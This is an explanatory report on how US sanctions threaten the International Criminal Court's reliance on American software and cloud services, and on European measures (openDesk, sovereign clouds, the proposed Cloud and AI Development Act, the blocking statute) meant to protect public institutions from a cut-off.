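A court official estimated that more than 90% of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on US companies at the start of 2025, according to *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), the Asser Institute's interview with the sanctions researcher James Patrick Sexton.

The dependence grew over years when it caused little concern. Herman von Hebel, who became registrar in 2013, told JusticeInfo that the aim was to get judges and lawyers off paper, and that suppliers' nationality was not yet being discussed. Member states meanwhile held the court's budget to "zero growth", which he thought harmed its IT security. The prosecutor's office also insisted on having its own systems. By 2018, three of the five main software products used across the court came from Microsoft.

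The prosecutor's evidence systems came later, as parts of Project Harmony:

- RelativityOne, from 2022, is Relativity's cloud platform, on which staff store, search and review evidence.
- OTPLink, from May 2023, is an online portal through which witnesses, campaign groups and states submit material. It uses machine learning to help staff sort what arrives.
- eVault, from August 2023, is a central store for the office's electronic evidence, supplied by a company based in Boston.

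The court signed its five-year, $2.5 million contract for RelativityOne in 2022, so it will have to renew or replace the platform in 2027, the same year the wind-down period ends.

### Why evidence is harder to move than email

An office can replace its word processor in stages. Staff may complain about the formatting, but a letter written in one program will open in another. Switching to a new calendar program won't lead anyone to challenge a conviction.

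Suppose a witness sends the prosecutor a phone video of a shooting. Years later, the court must be able to show that the file is the one the witness sent. Investigators normally calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and keep a log of everyone who has handled it. The video is easy to copy to a new system, and investigators can use the hash to check that the copy is exact. The log is harder to transfer because it is part of the old system's database.

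Court staff may have translated the speech in a video held as evidence, tagged a suspect, linked the scene to a satellite image, hidden a bystander's face, and recorded whether the defence has received a copy. Each supplier stores this information in its own way, so moving it to another supplier can lose or misplace some of it. Losing the marks that hide a protected witness's name could endanger the witness, and defence lawyers could argue that the trial was unfair if the disclosure records were lost.

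The court would therefore have to run the old and new systems side by side during live cases and compare them. That requires the old supplier's cooperation, or at least continued access to its system. A backup made in advance would save the videos, but it might leave staff with millions of files and little record of what they had already established about them.

### How far the move to openDesk has gone

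The court began with the easier part, its office software. On 31 October 2025 it confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's programs with openDesk, an open-source suite for email, documents and calendars. ZenDiS, a public company that the German interior ministry founded in 2022, develops openDesk. Because the code is open, the court can run the programs on its own machines or choose another host. Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025) put the number of workstations at about 1,800.

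Zavala Giler told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the court had to reduce its dependence, even if this was "expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term" (Brussels Signal, 2025).

In March 2026 Thorne said the court was still working with Microsoft and its progress was unclear. By September the court had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), a Dutch news agency report based on the Financial Times. Nazhat Shameem Khan, one of the sanctioned deputy prosecutors, told the newspaper that the court was building a "buffer" and had found emergency solutions for health insurance and banking. It had also paid staff months in advance.

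This is good evidence that the court has replaced its everyday office software, but weaker evidence that it has stopped using Microsoft products altogether, because openDesk does not replace the Windows operating system or the prosecutor's evidence platform. Sexton said in October that the court had reduced its reliance on American companies but that separating from them completely was nearly impossible.

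### Three unconfirmed reports from September 2026

Three stronger claims circulated that month, and all remain unconfirmed.

One claim was that the court had decided to drop every system under US control. This fits the registrar's stated aim, but even after such a decision the court would be far from having dropped them all, and the reports about openDesk concern a much smaller change.

Another unconfirmed claim was that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider, had withdrawn from working with the court for fear of sanctions. If true, this would matter a great deal, because open-source software still needs somebody to host and maintain it, and a European supplier would have left before the US had even designated the court. The risk to the court's account at ABN AMRO makes the withdrawal believable but does not confirm it.

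The Russian state agency TASS, citing a single defence lawyer, also reported that Microsoft had ended its cooperation with the court. The lawyer may have seen the court move to openDesk and assumed that Microsoft had caused it. In October 2025 a Microsoft spokesperson had said that nothing prevented the company from serving the court in future. General License 14 appears to let Microsoft continue serving the court, though the company could still choose not to.

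### What could change before April

The court called the designation an assault on the rule of law, and Akane said the court would continue its mandate. Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK jointly expressed strong disagreement. The European Parliament awarded its Sakharov Prize for human rights to the court and its officials (Mr. Online, *Internationaal Strafhof wint Sacharov-prijs te midden van Amerikaanse sancties*, 2026). In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Alfred Reboul (2026) argued that condemnation was not enough and urged the EU to activate its blocking statute before the licence expires.

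American judges could also intervene. Three of the sanctioned ICC judges are suing to overturn their designations and the executive order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Their case was pending when the US designated the court. The court's designation depends on the same order, so a ruling that struck down the order would remove the designation's basis. A narrower ruling might help only the three judges. DAWN's suit, filed in July 2026, relies on Americans' right to free speech, so winning it would not obviously protect a company that sells software to the court.

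Thorne had predicted in March that sanctions on the whole court would bring it to a halt. That had not happened by late November, when the trial of Rodrigo Duterte was due to open with Guillou as one of its three judges. But the licences were still in force, so this was not a proper test of the prediction.

The US showed little sign of backing down. At a summit in China in November, Trump joined Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, in warning the court not to abuse its power. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the US wants the court to have jurisdiction only over nationals of member states. Some diplomats said privately that the rules on prosecuting sitting leaders of non-member states could be clarified.

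On 7 December the 125 members unanimously agreed to form a contact group of up to eleven states, including the Netherlands, to seek relief from the sanctions (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). They did not adopt the American demands. Even if they later did, an amendment to the court's jurisdiction would need ratification by seven-eighths of the members and would take effect a year after that, so the most the contact group could offer Washington by 7 April is a promise or a clarification.

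## Can Europe protect its institutions from a cut-off?

In March 2025, the Dutch parliament passed motions urging the government to depend less on US software companies and to build a cloud platform under Dutch control. Reports in May that Khan had lost his email gave MPs a local example of the risk, and three Christian Democrats asked the questions that ministers answered in July.

Civil servants were less sure how to respond. Ludo Baauw, who runs the Dutch cloud provider Intermax, told de Volkskrant that at least ten vital public organisations had asked him how to reduce their reliance on US clouds, NL Times reported. Baauw, whose company benefits from such concerns, said a typical migration takes six months to three years. Four ministries that share an office-software programme had considered replacing Microsoft Teams but kept it, partly because they already had the licences. The interior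 ministry said it was reconsidering, but even openBSW, the version meant to be more independent, used Microsoft's management software.

According to the explanatory text of the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), EU providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered since. Because the market is growing, a steady 15% still means that these providers sell more each year.

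### Microsoft's promise to go to court

At the end of April 2025, Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to "suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe", it would contest the order in court. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, making it binding on the parent company as well as its subsidiaries. As evidence that it meant this, Microsoft cited four lawsuits it had brought against the Obama administration and a Supreme Court victory over immigrant employees' rights during Trump's first term.

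The promise is most useful against a sweeping order, such as one to stop serving a whole country. Even then, a company that sues must normally obey the order until a judge suspends it. Anthropic had to withdraw its models the same evening it received an order from Washington. Washington lifted that order in less than three weeks, and a lawsuit usually takes longer than that.

It is much less clear that the promise would help a sanctioned court. Microsoft's cloud operations in Europe would continue if it closed one customer's tenant, so the company could argue that nobody had ordered it to suspend them. Microsoft also offered the contract term only to national governments and the European Commission, so the offer did not cover the ICC.

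Microsoft also planned, in case it lost in court, to store copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them to keep services running. "What use is that to me as a customer? None," Baauw told de Volkskrant. His criticism is a little unfair, because the copies are meant for Microsoft's partners. But a partner would also need data centres, the customers' data and engineers who know how to run the code. It would have to assemble these before an emergency, because a ministry whose email has stopped cannot wait while another company learns to operate Microsoft's cloud.

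### Delos and other clouds that Europeans run

Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, comes closer to having those things ready. It is building a cloud for the German public sector that uses Microsoft's software but is run by German staff in German data centres. In France, Capgemini and Orange own a similar venture called Bleu.

In November 2025, Delos and Microsoft signed an agreement to keep services running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe, according to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025). TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* describes it as a memorandum of understanding that gives Delos the legal right to use the Microsoft code it needs in an emergency. Delos and Bleu also agreed to help each other in extreme situations, such as a military conflict or a cyberattack.

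Accounts differ on who would benefit. Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances* says the aim is to protect European organisations that use Microsoft's services, and that Delos could continue to serve them in a cloud managed by SAP. Bloomberg Law's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) limits the promise to Delos's own government clients. The narrower version is more plausible, because Delos could hardly take on every Microsoft customer in Europe at short notice.

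If a European company runs the sign-in service, Microsoft can't lock out an official by refusing to renew a token, but it can still stop sending updates. The agreement covers an order that stops Microsoft, but not US sanctions against one of Delos's customers. SAP would then be serving a sanctioned body, and because it does a great deal of business in the US, it would have good reason to fear secondary sanctions.

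A ministry can go further and run a disconnected cloud, in which the supplier's software works on the ministry's own machines without a link to the supplier. Nobody can then switch it off remotely, but the ministry has to employ people to maintain it, bring in updates by hand and renew the licences before they expire. It can also use only the AI models it has installed.

The European Commission sharply criticises the special European versions of their services that cloud providers have launched. It argues that they leave the core problems unsolved, because foreign law can still reach the service and somebody could still degrade or disrupt it. This criticism is fair when a US company still operates the service from its own European data centres, but too harsh for Bleu or Delos, where the US company has given up daily control.

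The Commission was more lenient when buying cloud services itself. It rates providers with its Cloud Sovereignty Framework, a set of 48 criteria covering legal control, data, operations and supply chains. In April 2026 it awarded four contracts worth up to €180 million in total. One winning group, led by the Belgian company Proximus, uses services from S3NS, a French company that is controlled by the defence group Thales and operates Google's cloud technology. In *Europe wants more than promises from American tech*, a Fortune commentary by staff of the public relations firm Edelman, Lascano Tribin (2026) notes that this bid qualified but that the three built around European technology received a higher sovereignty rating.

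### The four levels of the proposed Act

The framework guides the Commission's own purchases. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would impose similar tests on public bodies throughout the EU. The criteria for its four "Union assurance levels" are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| Level | Who may provide the service | Protection against a foreign cut-off | Who checks |
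|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any company established in the EU, including a US firm's subsidiary, with its data and machines there | No specific rule | The provider itself |
| 2 | The same, with staff and technical support in the EU too | A foreign-owned provider must show that it has prevented foreign disruption and need not enforce foreign sanctions. Every provider needs a plan for replacing foreign software | An independent auditor |
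| 3 | A provider free of foreign control, with EU citizens as staff, unless the Commission approves its home country | As for level 2, with the rules on foreign owners applying to providers from approved countries | An independent auditor |
| 4 | A provider free of foreign control, with no exceptions | Foreigners must not control the software's development either | An independent auditor |

To meet level 2, a US-owned provider would have to show that its owner could not oblige it to enforce American sanctions, although the owner's managers risk prison if they ignore the sanctions. A strict auditor might conclude that no US subsidiary can pass. But Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion warn in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report for the think tank Open Future, that level 2 would leave room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements involving the big US providers. The provider would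 choose and pay the auditor, which makes leniency more likely, though national authorities could object to the result.

American ownership is a much bigger obstacle at level 3. The Commission could approve a foreign country only if that country has no measures to compel a provider to disrupt its service or enforce sanctions that EU or national law does not accept. US sanctions law appears to fail that test. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, pointed instead to the CLOUD Act, which she said makes level 3 difficult for American companies (Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*). Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) overstates the obstacle by describing the four levels as standards that no US provider can legally meet, since level 1 is plainly open to them.

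Bleu and Delos might reach level 3 even though they depend on Microsoft's code. That level permits foreign software if the provider blocks remote controls, has the security-relevant parts of the code audited and keeps a migration plan. Level 4 would exclude them because Microsoft decides how the software develops. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, a law firm's analysis, observes that which requirements a provider can meet depends more on its corporate structure and home country than on its engineering. That emphasis seems right for cut-offs, since Khan did not lose his email through a technical fault.

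Hardware is outside the test altogether, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on American chips.

### Which public bodies would have to move?

Each EU state would have a year after the Act takes effect to identify the public activities that matter for "public order", which includes justice and defence, and to assign them level 2, 3 or 4. All other activities would need only level 1. Irion's report estimates that these make up about 70% of public-sector activities, and criticises the Act for leaving them out of its assessment of disruption risks.

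This is a serious weakness if the aim is to prevent cut-offs. An office that handles no secrets risks little if a foreign investigator obtains its data, but it still cannot work without email. The Commission replies, in effect, that protection should be proportionate and that most public services do not need the highest levels.

A body that has to change provider would get at most 12 months, which is optimistic if Baauw's estimate of up to three years is right. Public buyers could also claim an exemption if no adequate alternative exists or if the cost would be disproportionate. The institutions most locked into an American supplier could make that case most easily, and a cut-off would also hurt them most.

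The Act would give the ICC little direct help. The court is neither an EU body nor a national authority, so the Act would not require it to change anything, although the court could consult the public list of approved services.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), last updated on 18 November, still classes the proposal as legislation in progress. It reports that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. If the Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in 2027, the risk assessments would be due in 2028 and some public bodies could still be moving their systems in 2029.

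In June 2026 the European Commission also decided that Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds should face strict rules to improve competition, according to Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers* (2026). If those rules make switching easier, a ministry could leave a provider sooner, but the rules would not oblige the provider to keep serving it.

### The blocking statute

The EU already has one law aimed directly at foreign sanctions, a 1996 regulation called the blocking statute. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. The annex covers American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and the EU extended the Iranian part in 2018. A company that would suffer serious damage by disobeying the US can ask the Commission for permission to comply.

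The leading case is *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in December 2021. Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, had a branch in Hamburg that relied on Telekom Deutschland for its telephone and internet connections. Telekom Deutschland belongs to a group that earned about half its revenue in the US. In November 2018, days after US sanctions on the bank took effect, Telekom Deutschland ended all the contracts without giving a reason.

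The judges held that the ban on compliance applies even if no US authority has given the company an order. The ban therefore covers the usual case, in which companies overcomply out of fear without waiting for an order. The judges also accepted that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, where national law allows it. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was obeying the listed sanctions, it must prove that it had another motive.

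If it fails, a national court can cancel the termination and make the company continue the service. But the judges said the national court must weigh the statute's aims against the company's probable losses, and cancellation must not affect the company disproportionately. The company's case is weaker if it never asked the Commission for an exemption.

This ruling would give the ICC a useful argument against a Dutch bank or hosting company that dropped it in the week the US licence expired. The argument would be weakest against the companies most exposed to US penalties. A bank facing fines in the billions could plausibly tell a judge that keeping the ICC as a client would ruin it, while a small host with no American customers would struggle to justify dropping the court.

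The statute would also apply to Microsoft's subsidiaries in the EU, but not to their American parent. A subsidiary might be unable to comply with both EU and US law. If the parent controls the sign-in system, a ruling against the subsidiary might not restore anyone's account.

For now the ICC cannot use this argument. The annex did not include the sanctions against the court when the US designated the court in October 2026, and Reboul was still calling for the EU to activate the statute afterwards. The Commission can add a law to the annex by itself, but the Parliament and the member states then normally have two months to object. In 2018 the Commission adopted the Iran update on 6 June, and the change took effect on 7 August. On the same timetable, the Commission would have to act by early February 2027 to protect the court by 7 April.

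### What each protection would stop

The ratings below are judgements based on how each measure works, because no European government has yet had to test one against a full cut-off.

| Protection | Data demand | Sanction on one person | Sanction on a whole institution | Withdrawal of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's promise to sue | Some help, through a separate promise to challenge demands where the law allows | Probably none | Doubtful, especially for a body like the ICC | None for another company's model |
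| European-run cloud with US software | Good, if the US company has no access | Good, unless the operator fears US penalties | Good for a time, with the same fear and no updates | Only for models that it runs itself |
| Disconnected cloud | Strong | Strong | Strong at first, weaker as updates lapse | Only for installed models |
| Proposed Act, level 1 | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Proposed Act, level 2 | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | A replacement plan at best |
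| Proposed Act, levels 3 and 4 | Strong | Good, but secondary sanctions remain | Good, but secondary sanctions remain | Better at level 4, if the model counts as part of the service |
| Blocking statute, if extended to the ICC sanctions | None | Some, against European suppliers | Some, against European suppliers | None |
| Open-weight model on the institution's own machines | Strong for what staff type into it | Strong | Strong | Strong for the model it already has |

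### Is independence worth the money?

The European Commission believes the Act would pay for itself. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) argues that most of the costs are one-off or transitional, whereas several of the benefits recur. Public authorities would save money by using more open-source software, buying jointly and sharing spare computing capacity. Cloud providers would need only one sovereignty audit for the whole EU. The summary gives no euro figure for either the costs or the savings, which makes its conclusion hard to check.

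The technology industry objects to the proposal. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), published the day the proposal came out, set out the first objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google. In October a technology lobbying group argued that the Commission's figures were far off and that abandoning US clouds could cost Europe billions. Hale (2026), in *Tech giants warn Europe ditching their cloud services could cost billions*, suggests that this argument is self-interested.

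European businesses spend roughly €264 billion a year on US cloud services and software, and a cost of €5 billion would be about 2% of that. But the same sum would strain public bodies' budgets more, because they account for only part of Europe's cloud use.

The sceptics' better argument is that a ministry moving to a weaker service would lose functions and staff time every day to guard against a cut-off that may never come. Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026) points out that European providers are growing but remain a fraction of the size of those three companies. Civil servants would also have to learn the new system. One person who worked on openBSW said of Dutch officials that "all they know is Microsoft".

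Those who consider dependence the worse option can point out that it harms customers even without a cut-off. The Commission lists monopoly pricing among the risks, along with political and economic coercion. A supplier can raise its prices if a ministry needs three years to leave. A government that fears losing its cloud might also soften a law or drop an investigation, and nobody would include that in the cost of its software contract.

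An institution can prepare before settling this argument. Dutch law already requires operators of critical infrastructure to have a backup plan, and Baauw's company has been helping hospitals and other institutions keep copies of their email in the Netherlands so that they could still read it after a cut-off. Keeping these copies costs far less than replacing Microsoft.
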